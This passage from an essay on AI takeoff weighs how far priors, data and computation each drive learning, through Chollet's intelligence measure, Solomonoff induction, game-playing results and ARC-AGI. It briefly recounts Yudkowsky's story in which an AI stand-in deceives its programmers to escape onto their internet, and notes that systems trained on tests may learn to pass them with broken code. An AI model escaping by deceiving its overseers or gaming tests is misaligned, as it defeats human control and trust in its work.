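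The boundary matters for takeoff. If the simple core of intelligence that Byrnes expects exists and is short, the formula can separate it from knowledge quite well. But if people learn quickly because evolution gave them many assumptions about their surroundings, the formula can't clearly determine how much of their advantage is learning ability. An engineer trying to match them might then have to supply those assumptions or let a machine acquire them from data.

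The innate knowledge that Chollet wants to control for is core knowledge. The psychological theory of that name holds that people start life with four systems of assumptions and abilities:

- Objects hold together, persist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- People can compare, add and subtract small numbers of things.
- Space has distances and directions, and objects have an inside and an outside.

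Chollet argues that humans' innate knowledge must be fairly small, because evolution writes information into genes slowly and can record only what stays stable for a very long time. He thinks humans share most of this knowledge with other species, especially other primates, but acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly what it includes. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who suggest there may be a fifth system, for representing social partners.

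A tester can avoid measuring priors by setting tasks that require only core knowledge. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test on this principle. He specified that systems with fewer priors would be at a disadvantage on such a test, and that nobody should use it for systems with more.

### Where pretraining belongs

In the basic version of Chollet's formalism, a system starts each task with only what its developers built in. A pretrained language model starts with knowledge that its developers didn't write by hand. Chollet says his definitions extend readily to systems that keep learning from one task to the next.

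Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience matters because the formula counts the two differently before adding them together. Suppose the pretraining text contains 400 bits relevant to our 1,000-bit task, and the model encounters them ten times before learning them. Information counts as experience each time the model encounters it without having learned it, so these bits add 4 to the denominator as experience but only 0.4 as priors. If other information adds 0.1 and the difficulty is 0.2, the model scores 0.4 with pretraining as a prior and about 0.05 with pretraining as experience. The difficulty might also differ between the two cases, since it depends on the initial system.

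Whether to count pretraining as a prior or as experience depends on the question. Treating it as a prior makes sense for predicting how a finished model will cope with an unfamiliar task. A forecaster who wants to know whether better algorithms could make up for a shortage of data should count it as experience, because the pretraining text is what a better algorithm would have to do without.

### Objections to the definition

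Gurevich, a computer scientist, admires Chollet's paper but finds the mathematics unconvincing. Chollet notes that changing the machine changes a complexity only by a constant. But he defines difficulty as a ratio of two complexities, and adding the same constant to both changes the ratio. In Gurevich's example, 1 bit is missing from a 100-bit solution, so the difficulty is 0.01. Another programming language might add a million bits to both lengths, which would make the ratio 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1.

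A million bits is an extreme case, and Gurevich accepts that in principle we could fix one carefully chosen language. The effect also depends on the size of the solution. Adding 10 bits to each length would raise the difficulty in his example tenfold, to 0.1, but would raise System A's difficulty only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

His other objection, that the complexities are uncomputable, is harder to get around. No computable estimate can stay within a fixed distance of the true values for all strings. The figures for Systems A and B are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones for a child or a language model. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really need the formalism, except perhaps as inspiration.

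Chollet himself writes that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, that his is not the "one true" definition, and that its purpose is to guide research and the design of tests. Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant, who won the Turing Award in 2010, for his opinion. Valiant asked in reply what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to, and doubted that any model could match the broad way people use the word "intelligence".

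Chen (2026) raises a similar worry in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judging six kinds of definition by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, including exactness and closeness to ordinary usage. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency fits ordinary usage badly. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so under this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender of Chollet could reply that ordinary usage mixes learning ability with skill, and that the definition is meant to separate them.

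Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly but learns the last tenth faster. Chollet's formula can compare them by how much information each needed to reach a fixed level of skill, but the result may depend on the level chosen. Chen's complaint that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power is less persuasive, since Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for the relevant information it uses.

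Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition may be easier to test, but it doesn't separate learning ability from knowledge, because people who know more about a subject usually make better predictions about it.

Chollet's formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, though he lists them as things a later version could include. Two systems that each need three examples therefore get the same score even if one computes for a second and the other for a century, a difference that a takeoff forecast would have to take into account.

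AIXI is the extreme case, with a definition that fits on a page and contains almost no facts about the world. In this it resembles the simple core that Byrnes describes. But AIXI works by considering every computable environment, which no real computer could do, so it is weak evidence that such a simple core could run fast enough on real hardware to cause a sudden takeoff.

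## A superintelligence with a webcam: how much can be learned from almost no data

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky suggested that an ideal reasoner such as AIXI could learn a lot about the world from very little data. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. If that is right, a new AI could make up for a lack of data by thinking harder, and a shortage of data would do little to slow a takeoff.

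### The falling apple

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as binary digits and find that they form a grid of about 4.2 million digits, which takes six weeks or so to complete. Another grid arrives every ten years. The scientists' best guess is that the grids are pictures of a five-dimensional world. The second grid shows that objects in that world move, the third shows how the motion changes, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

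The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens who send the pictures stand for its programmers. The aliens think so slowly that half a billion years of human planning takes three of their days. By the end, the humans have talked their way onto the aliens' internet and tricked someone into building nanomachines for them.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, and he uses the apple to show how much better he thinks a reasoner could do. It takes three frames to see acceleration, because two positions give a speed and a third gives a change in speed. He wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely rival to Newton's theory, not that it would believe it. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost of a summary, has a more modest version in which a large team gets something like Galileo's account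 of falling bodies from one or two frames.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2023) took the passage to mean that the superintelligence would find these theories likely, and argued that it would not. titotal grants that two frames might reveal a solid object in three dimensions, if the apple turns slightly between them, and that a third might suggest acceleration. After that, each frame adds less than the one before. Nothing in the video shows that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To reach Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view was off screen.

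titotal's post includes a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Near the end titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity in the code. A reasoner that deduced Newton's law from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

If Yudkowsky meant only that general relativity would be under consideration, he is probably right, but the video of the apple contributes little to that. An ideal reasoner gives every computable theory some probability before the first frame. At a webcam's precision, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall, so the video doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to state, it is 2^100 times less likely both before and after the video. Some defenders of the passage think the two theories may be about equally simple for a reasoner who knows the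 right mathematics. In that case, relativity's simplicity would make it a serious candidate even before the video.

### How little data an ideal predictor needs

Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff began developing around 1960. The predictor starts with every program that could generate its observations and gives each program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). It drops any program that gets a digit wrong and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest.

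If the world involves no chance, we can derive a limit on the predictor's errors. Suppose the true program is K bits long. Whenever the predictor gives probability p to the digit that actually comes next, the total weight of the remaining programs shrinks to a fraction p of what it was. The total starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the true program. The product of the p's is therefore at least 2^(−K), so the sum of −ln p is at most K ln 2. The probability of error at each step, 1 − p, is never more than −ln p, so the error probabilities over an infinite future add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 × K.

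*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives this bound and a similar one for worlds that involve chance. In a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is below 700. A predictor that always guesses the more likely digit makes at most 1,000 mistakes, since each mistake at least halves the remaining weight. One of the grids in Yudkowsky's story has over 4 million digits, so a single picture could in principle be enough to learn a fairly complicated set of laws.

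The bound is weaker than this suggests. K has to cover everything that determines the video, including the camera, the lighting and the shape of the apple. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors come, so the predictor might do well for a million frames and then fail when someone points the camera at the night sky. And it covers only predictions, so the predictor can meet it without being able to distinguish between theories that imply the same video, however different they are otherwise.

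It also assumes that some program accounts for the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences that are only partly regular, such as 00 11 00 00 11, where every digit appears twice but the choice of digit may follow no rule. The predictor's errors on the second copies still shrink towards zero. But for some partial patterns, the total error on the predictable digits grows without limit.

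The larger difficulty is computing power. Like AIXI, the predictor has to consider more programs than any real computer could run. There are about 2^1000 strings of just 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An ideal predictor thus needs few observations but unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine infinite computing power, and he was willing to bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would not come close to using its data efficiently.

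### The argument against zero-knowledge superintelligence

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OneManyNone (2023) tried to work out what a system with limited computing can learn from limited data. OneManyNone is the pseudonym of a computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain. The essay's original title referred to "zero-knowledge" intelligence, meaning a system that starts with no knowledge but learns so well that it can infer everything from almost no data. OneManyNone thinks such a system is mathematically impossible.

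The argument starts from the limits of data. If we know only that the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second is female, no amount of intelligence can tell us the sex of the third. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit, since one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he adds that a limit need not be low, since the power of a supernova is limited too. OneManyNone doesn't rely on this limit and is willing to assume that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity.

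A system may also be unable to work out what its data imply. A map determines the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. OneManyNone admits that the analogy is loose, because nobody has stated the discovery of gravity as a precise problem, and the discovery might need few steps. He claims only that it needs some minimum number of steps, and that a system able to skip any must already have known something.

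One reader replied that approximate methods can find routes through millions of cities that are within a few per cent of the shortest, so there might also be a good shortcut for Solomonoff induction. OneManyNone doubted that any one shortcut would work everywhere, and thought a system would need knowledge to choose between shortcuts.

A recent theorem gives both of them some support. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that fall short of the ideal one by a small amount η, measured in bits. Averaged over possible worlds, weighted by probability, the extra error is of the order of η. In a particular world with prior probability w, it can be as large as η/w. Suppose η is 0.01 and w is one in a million. The ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14, but the approximate one's could be of the order of 10,000. This happens if the approximate predictor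 saves computation by guessing at random in a situation to which it assigns very low probability, and that situation is common in the actual world.

According to OneManyNone, real systems get round the limits on computing by storing abstractions and reusing them. A child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition, and training a neural network does something similar on a much larger scale. OneManyNone concludes that intelligence consists mostly of the abstractions a system already has, and that the speed of acquiring new ones is almost secondary. Li and Teng similarly describe a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt as using a method of inference worked out during training.

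This seems to favour the view that capability is accumulated content, but the content doesn't all have to come from outside. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games from the rules alone, learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase that amount. One example is the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for cells on a grid produce shapes that travel in predictable ways. An observer without enough computing power to simulate every cell does better to learn how the shapes behave.

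Another reader asked whether the AI with the webcam could play several million games of Go against itself. OneManyNone supposed so, and replied that this would count as a lot of processing. This concession matters for takeoff because a system that can build abstractions by computing needs only more processing time, not more data from the world.

### Building the knowledge in

Someone might reply that a designer could build the right assumptions, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases, into the system from the start. For example, a convolutional network processes an image through a small sliding window, which builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. OneManyNone counts such biases as knowledge. If a randomly initialised network happened to match a trained one exactly, it would hold the same knowledge without having learned anything. When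 a reader objected that architecture also limits what a network can ever learn, OneManyNone admitted having been careless and called starting information and architecture two forms of inductive bias.

An earlier proof in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) partly supports this step. For any predictor a computer can run, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the one it predicts. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits itself, even with unlimited data and time.

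Those n bits needn't be facts about the world, though. The predictor Legg describes runs all programs of up to n bits and stores one large number, the count of those that produce endless output. A very simple predictor can also learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. So the proof rules out a simple program that learns everything, but not a fairly simple one that learns a world like ours, which is all Byrnes's simple core would have to do.

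OneManyNone also doubts that people could write the necessary knowledge into a machine, and cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. By OneManyNone's account, Sutton argued that hand-crafted systems repeatedly fail and that learning on a larger scale works better. Programmers in computer vision used to write rules for finding edges and counting how many pointed each way, but networks that learned their own rules did better. Convolutional networks have since largely given way to transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions and may develop similar structures during training. OneManyNone infers that only another superintelligence could design a superintelligence with the right biases for discovering gravity.

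This history is good evidence against writing knowledge in by hand. It is weaker evidence about how much data a machine needs, because the methods that worked best were general learning methods, and a better one might need less. As OneManyNone notes, developers can also copy a trained system, which evolution could not do. Even if one model has to learn slowly, its successors can start from what it learned.

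### How slow is slow?

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, OneManyNone concludes that no system goes instantly from knowing nothing to superintelligence, and that training must be slow and wasteful. A reader asked what "slow" was relative to, and noted that toddlers need few examples even though the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. OneManyNone agreed that the argument lacked rigour, and explained that it was mainly a reply to people who doubt neural networks because the networks need so much data. The argument establishes that learning takes some minimum number of steps, but a computer could take anywhere from an afternoon to a century to complete them.

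A second reader objected that a superintelligence need not settle on one explanation. It could keep millions of theories in memory, weight them by probability, and act on what most of them imply. For example, it could act on the prediction that objects fall before it had a correct theory of gravity. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this idea back to Epicurus, who taught that we should keep every theory that fits the evidence. OneManyNone replied that each theory takes processing to build. Go programs, for instance, could not try every sequence of moves, and succeeded by learning from a huge number of games which moves to consider. That is a good objection to keeping an infinite list of theories, but a machine could still hold far more of them than a person can. The second reader still thought three frames were probably too few to act on effectively.

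A third reader thought that the limits on learning were real but surprisingly high compared with what people and animals achieve. Computers can only multiply so fast, too, but this reader wouldn't bet on all of humanity to out-multiply a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. OneManyNone thought people might be close to the most efficient learners possible, because evolution selected against waste, but would not be surprised if they weren't. The essay therefore gives no reason to treat human learning speed as a ceiling.

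However, greater efficiency does not automatically mean a leap. A commenter on *That Alien Message* compared a reasoner that eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation to one that eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first still needs about 30 observations, less than half of the roughly 72 the second needs.

### Starting from nothing and starting from human knowledge

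OneManyNone's argument rules out an AI that starts with no knowledge and instantly deduces how the world works from a few observations. Hardly any forecast of fast takeoff depends on such an AI. The systems in these forecasts have already trained on much of what people have written, and one reader pointed out that they could also draw on tens of thousands of years of online video and audio. OneManyNone's premises even allow for learning to accelerate. If what a system can infer next depends on the abstractions it already has, a system with more of them should be able to learn faster.

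Such a system could still lack observations that nobody has made. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, one weighing about 160 kilograms, using purpose-built equipment shielded from the slightest draught. Early support for general relativity came from long records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of a solar eclipse. A model trained on physics textbooks already has these results and doesn't need to infer them from a falling apple. titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, but not without those experiments. If a fact hasn't been recorded and doesn't follow from what is known, even a perfect reasoner couldn't learn it until someone built an instrument to observe it.

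## Video and board games: players stripped of prior knowledge, and machines that start with none

People can often finish an unfamiliar video game within minutes, while a learning algorithm that starts from scratch may need millions of key presses. If OneManyNone is right that intelligence consists mostly of stored abstractions, people should lose much of their lead when they can't use those abstractions. Games are good for testing this because a researcher can redraw a game without changing its rules.

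### Hiding what people know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs ladders and platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward came at the end, and the researchers didn't tell players the goal, a format that the ARC-AGI-3 test later used for AI systems. They paid 120 people recruited online to finish the original game, and tested each altered version on a different 120 people.

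| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, monster and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures replace them (coins for monsters, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks covering every platform | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
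| The same, and platforms and ladders no longer share a texture | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The plain blocks hid what the objects were. Nearly everyone in the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were blocks. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players could guess that they were worth visiting. The decoys removed that clue too. Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

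Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most important prior was the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what particular objects mean, or which surfaces can be walked on or climbed, mattered less. Infants seem to acquire these priors in roughly the same order, starting with a primitive notion of objects by about two months.

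The ranking is less secure than the table suggests, because the two versions that support it each hid a second cue. The version with decoys also hid the objects' meanings. Hiding the meanings added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4. The version that removed similarity also disguised the platforms and ladders, and each of those changes added 2.9 minutes. The four kinds of knowledge may therefore matter about equally in this game.

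The version with everything hidden was so unpleasant that many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorizing the level.

### The algorithm on the same test

The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so the researchers compared people and machines on a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. People finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. When the researchers redrew it to hide what the objects were, people took 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. The algorithm, which sought out situations it couldn't yet predict, needed about 4 million inputs for each version.

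In further tests, hiding meanings, objects or climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the algorithm, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patterns alike. The test therefore showed that even this algorithm started with a prior.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the hidden knowledge helped. At 3,000 inputs a minute, players who had lost all the visual cues used about 60,000 inputs, eleven times as many as players of the original game. But the algorithm used over 60 times as many inputs on an easier game as the players without visual cues, not counting the runs in which it failed. Visual priors therefore explain a large part of the human advantage in this experiment, but probably not all of it.

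The rest isn't necessarily learning ability, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. The researchers themselves struggled to finish the game when they hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Priors can also hurt a player's score. In another small game with a robot and a princess, the researchers hid rewards in what looked like empty space. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

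### From 925 hours of Atari to two

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to reduce the amount of play that machines need, mostly on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The best-known early system is DQN, whose first version appeared in 2013. It is a neural network that looks at the screen and estimates, for each possible action, the total future reward. After each action, it can compare its estimate with a better-informed one:

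target = reward just received + γ × best estimate for the next screen

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the network's estimate for moving left is 10, the move earns 1 point, and the best estimate for the next screen is 12. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so training raises the estimate from 10 towards 11.8.

This method works, but it learns slowly. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play, while the human tester it was compared with had practised for two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, DQN's median score over 26 games was 96%.

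*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a system called EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the tester's score after two hours of play per game. It was the first system to beat the tester on this measure with so little data. Unlike DQN, EfficientZero learns a model that predicts what will happen in the game after a given action. Before moving, it uses this model to search through possible continuations.

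Its developers changed an earlier system, MuZero, which had a median of only 23% on the same two hours. Removing each change in turn shows how much it contributed:

- EfficientZero trains its model to predict a compressed description of the next screen. A reward is a single number, but this description contains hundreds, so each moment of play provides far more to learn from. Without this change, the median fell from 109% to 34%.
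- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps, because it is easier to foresee that a player will miss the ball than exactly when. Without this, the median was 55%.
- It re-evaluates old stretches of play with its current model, since its earlier decisions were worse. Without this, the median was 84%.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) later introduced BBF, a simpler system that got similar results without searching through a model. BBF relies on a larger network and on replaying stored experience. It updates its network eight times for every action, 32 times as often as DQN, which updates once every four actions. So much repetition can make a network memorize its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of the network to random values, moves the rest partway towards random values, and relearns from the stored play. Its interquartile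 mean, the average of the middle half of its results, was above the tester's level.

Both systems spend far longer computing than playing. BBF takes about ten hours on half of a high-end graphics processor to learn from two hours of a game, and EfficientZero takes about eight and a half hours on four graphics processors and 512 CPU cores.

### What "human level" means here

These systems get as much experience as the tester but start with much less knowledge. If we ignore computing, EfficientZero could therefore count as a better learner than the tester on a typical game in the set. Its developers may have tuned it to these games, however, which would be a hidden prior. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for such tuning in BBF by testing it on 29 other Atari games. Those games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN with about 500 times less data, and its design choices also improved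 its performance on them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. EfficientZero beat the tester on only 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 414 to the tester's 30.5. That is 1,432% on the normalized scale and accounts for over a quarter of EfficientZero's mean score of 194%. In Private Eye it scored 97 to the tester's 69,571, or about 0.1%. The benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge, on which Dubey and colleagues modelled their game. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence about the situations in which human priors may help most.

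The tester was also far from the best human player. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at about 1,230 times the tester's level, compared with an average of 112 times for the agent LBC.

Progress since then has been more modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) credits the best two-hour result to EfficientZero V2, a successor that also searches before each action. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model plays all the games and scores 110.4%, slightly below the 114.2% its developers got from an earlier system, STORM. Performance still varies widely between games. The system in *NASDAQ* (2026) averages 75 points in Boxing, where the tester scored 12, but only 1,183 in Alien, where the tester scored 7,128.

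In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) tested how much more a system could learn from the same two hours with extra computing. They trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their estimates, so that the copies' errors partly cancelled out. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, using about 8 times the computing. Enlarging BBF's network to a similar total size used 14 times the computing and lowered the score to 72%, probably because the network fitted its limited data too closely. Their baseline was a version of BBF with fewer updates per action, which needs less computing, so 96% isn't a record. The experiment still shows that extra computing can replace some experience, depending on how it is used.

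### AlphaZero: no human games

In board games, computation has almost completely replaced human data. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a result to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

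*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns. Its network starts with random settings. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero searches by simulating 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search chose it in 60% of the simulations, training pushes that probability towards 60%. Training also pushes the predicted result towards the actual one. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

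AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours of training, and the finished version lost none of the 100 games in their match. Stockfish used evaluation rules that people had written and refined, and a library of openings. AlphaZero had neither, but it found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

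The developers still gave AlphaZero some knowledge. They fitted its inputs and outputs to the board and moves of each game, and they supplied the complete rules. The rules matter most because they work as a perfect simulator, which let AlphaZero find out with very little computation what position any sequence of moves would lead to and who had won. It was also limited to games in which two players take turns, both see the whole board, and the game ends with a clear result.

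Within that class, the algorithm was quite general. OneManyNone argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that game-playing systems of this kind needed a new approach for each problem, and that mastering one task didn't help them learn another. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the first claim, since it used nearly the same settings for all three games. But it is consistent with the second, because its developers trained a separate network for each game, and nothing learned in chess carried over to shogi.

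A great deal of computing replaced the human games. The nine hours of chess training used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate games, work that would have taken one chip about five years. Ye and colleagues estimate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play 21 million games.

### What to count

AlphaZero's sample efficiency depends on what counts as experience. It learned chess from zero human games and 44 million games against itself, far more than any grandmaster has played. Neither number includes the rules it started with or the computing it used.

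The same problem affects the other comparisons. If only experience is counted, people were over a thousand times more efficient than the algorithm at the robot game, but part of that lead came from knowledge they already had. EfficientZero and BBF cut the experience needed from hundreds of hours to two, partly by using much more computation per frame. Priors, experience and computation can therefore partly substitute for one another, so a system can score well on a measure that counts only one of them by using a lot of the others. Even Chollet's formula has this problem, because it omits computation.

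A reader of OneManyNone's essay offered AlphaZero as an example of fast, general learning. The discussion led to a weaker version of the essay's thesis, that a system needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation. If that version is right, the important question for takeoff is where computation can produce good data.

### Where feedback is as cheap as in a game

Formal mathematics resembles chess in this respect, since a program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Much of programming is similar, because a computer can run code and test it in seconds. The tests are less reliable than the rules of chess, though, and a system that trains against them may learn to pass them with code that doesn't work. Like AlphaZero, AI in fields like these could become much better than people without waiting for more human examples.

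Ye and colleagues name robotic manipulation, healthcare and advertising as areas where so many attempts are impractical. A robot arm moves at a fixed speed and can break things, and patients may take years to recover or relapse. Existing records help, but Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a system trained only on records may fail in situations the records don't cover. Fields such as business strategy and politics may be harder still, because results come late and it is often unclear which decision caused them.

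A simulator could speed up some of these fields, but someone has to build it first. The rules of chess fit on a page and are exactly right, whereas an accurate simulator of the human body would require much of the biological knowledge that researchers want to discover with it. EfficientZero's success suggests that a machine can sometimes learn a useful simulator from modest experience. But a learned simulator has errors, and a system that searches it for the best plan may pick one that works only because of an error. The system would still have to test its plans in the real world, so progress would be faster than without a simulator but slower than in chess.

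Even where feedback is easy to get, a system needs hardware to generate its own experience. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that AI improves itself without more chips, so generating experience would have to share the existing chips with the system's other research. A better algorithm might learn more from each game or proof attempt, as EfficientZero did from each frame, but AlphaZero's nine hours of training would have taken years without its 5,000 chips.

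## The ARC-AGI tests: an attempt to hold priors and experience fixed

People and machines started the last section's video games with very different knowledge, and researchers could only estimate afterwards how much that mattered. Chollet's ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) tests try to remove the difference beforehand. Every puzzle is new, so nobody should have practised it, and solving it requires only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object.

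Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and offers prizes for good results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a puzzle in written English, for instance, would disadvantage any person or machine that hadn't learned the language.

### How the puzzles work

The first two versions of the test use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

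In a made-up example, the first pair starts with a blue shape of five cells and a red shape of two, and ends with only the blue shape. The rule could be to keep whatever is blue, the largest shape, or the colour that covers the most cells. In the second pair, a blue shape of three cells disappears and a yellow shape of six stays, so the rule isn't about blue. In the third pair, a green shape of five cells stays and two separate red shapes of three cells each disappear. Red covers more cells in total, so the rule isn't about the most common colour either. The largest shape stays in all three pairs, so if the new grid contains a grey shape of seven cells and a blue shape of four, the answer is the grey shape alone, in its original place.

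Someone who sees touching cells as a single object and can compare sizes knows enough to solve this task. A program without the idea of an object would have to learn it from three examples.

People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first test, ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The second test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles use rules with several steps and take people about 300 seconds each. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, to check that all of them could be solved.

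ARC Prize publishes some of the puzzles and keeps others hidden. It uses a fully private set for its competitions and a semi-private set for commercial models. The semi-private set is a little less secure, because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's computers. A score on the public puzzles is weaker evidence than a score on either hidden set, because the public answers are online and a developer can keep adjusting a system until it does well on them.

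### Seven ways to get a score

Systems have done well on ARC-AGI-1 with very different mixtures of priors, data and computing.

| System | Built-in knowledge | Training data | Computing | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search (2020) | Hand-written grid operations | The examples in each puzzle | Trying many combinations of operations | About 20%, private set |
| Training at test time (2024) | A neural network | Other ARC puzzles, then the examples in each test puzzle | Extra training for each test puzzle | 53.5%, private set |
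| o3 preview (December 2024) | A general language model | Broad pretraining and 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset | More than OpenAI offered in the public o3 | 87.5%, semi-private set |
| CompressARC (2025) | A network designed for grids | Only the puzzle it is solving | A small network trained from scratch for each puzzle | About 20–34%, public puzzles |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | A small network that repeatedly revises its answer | ARC puzzles and altered copies | Much less than a large language model | About 44%, public evaluation set |
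| Cognizant's model (September 2026) | Grid coordinates and hand-written checks | ARC puzzles and altered copies | About four hours on one graphics processor, including training | About 76%, public evaluation set |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | A general language model | Broad pretraining | Long reasoning on each puzzle | 97.5%, semi-private set |

The program that won in 2020 searched for a sequence of operations that reproduced every example in a puzzle. With a library of 100 operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep the largest shape", there are a million possible sequences of three and 100 million of four. The search therefore works only if the programmer has chosen operations that make the solutions short. Much of the credit belongs to the programmer, as it does with Evans's ANALOGY.

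Training at test time is closer to learning. The system makes extra exercises from a new puzzle's own examples, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, and trains its network on them before it answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports the 53.5% figure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports 55.5% for a team called MindsAI in the same year.

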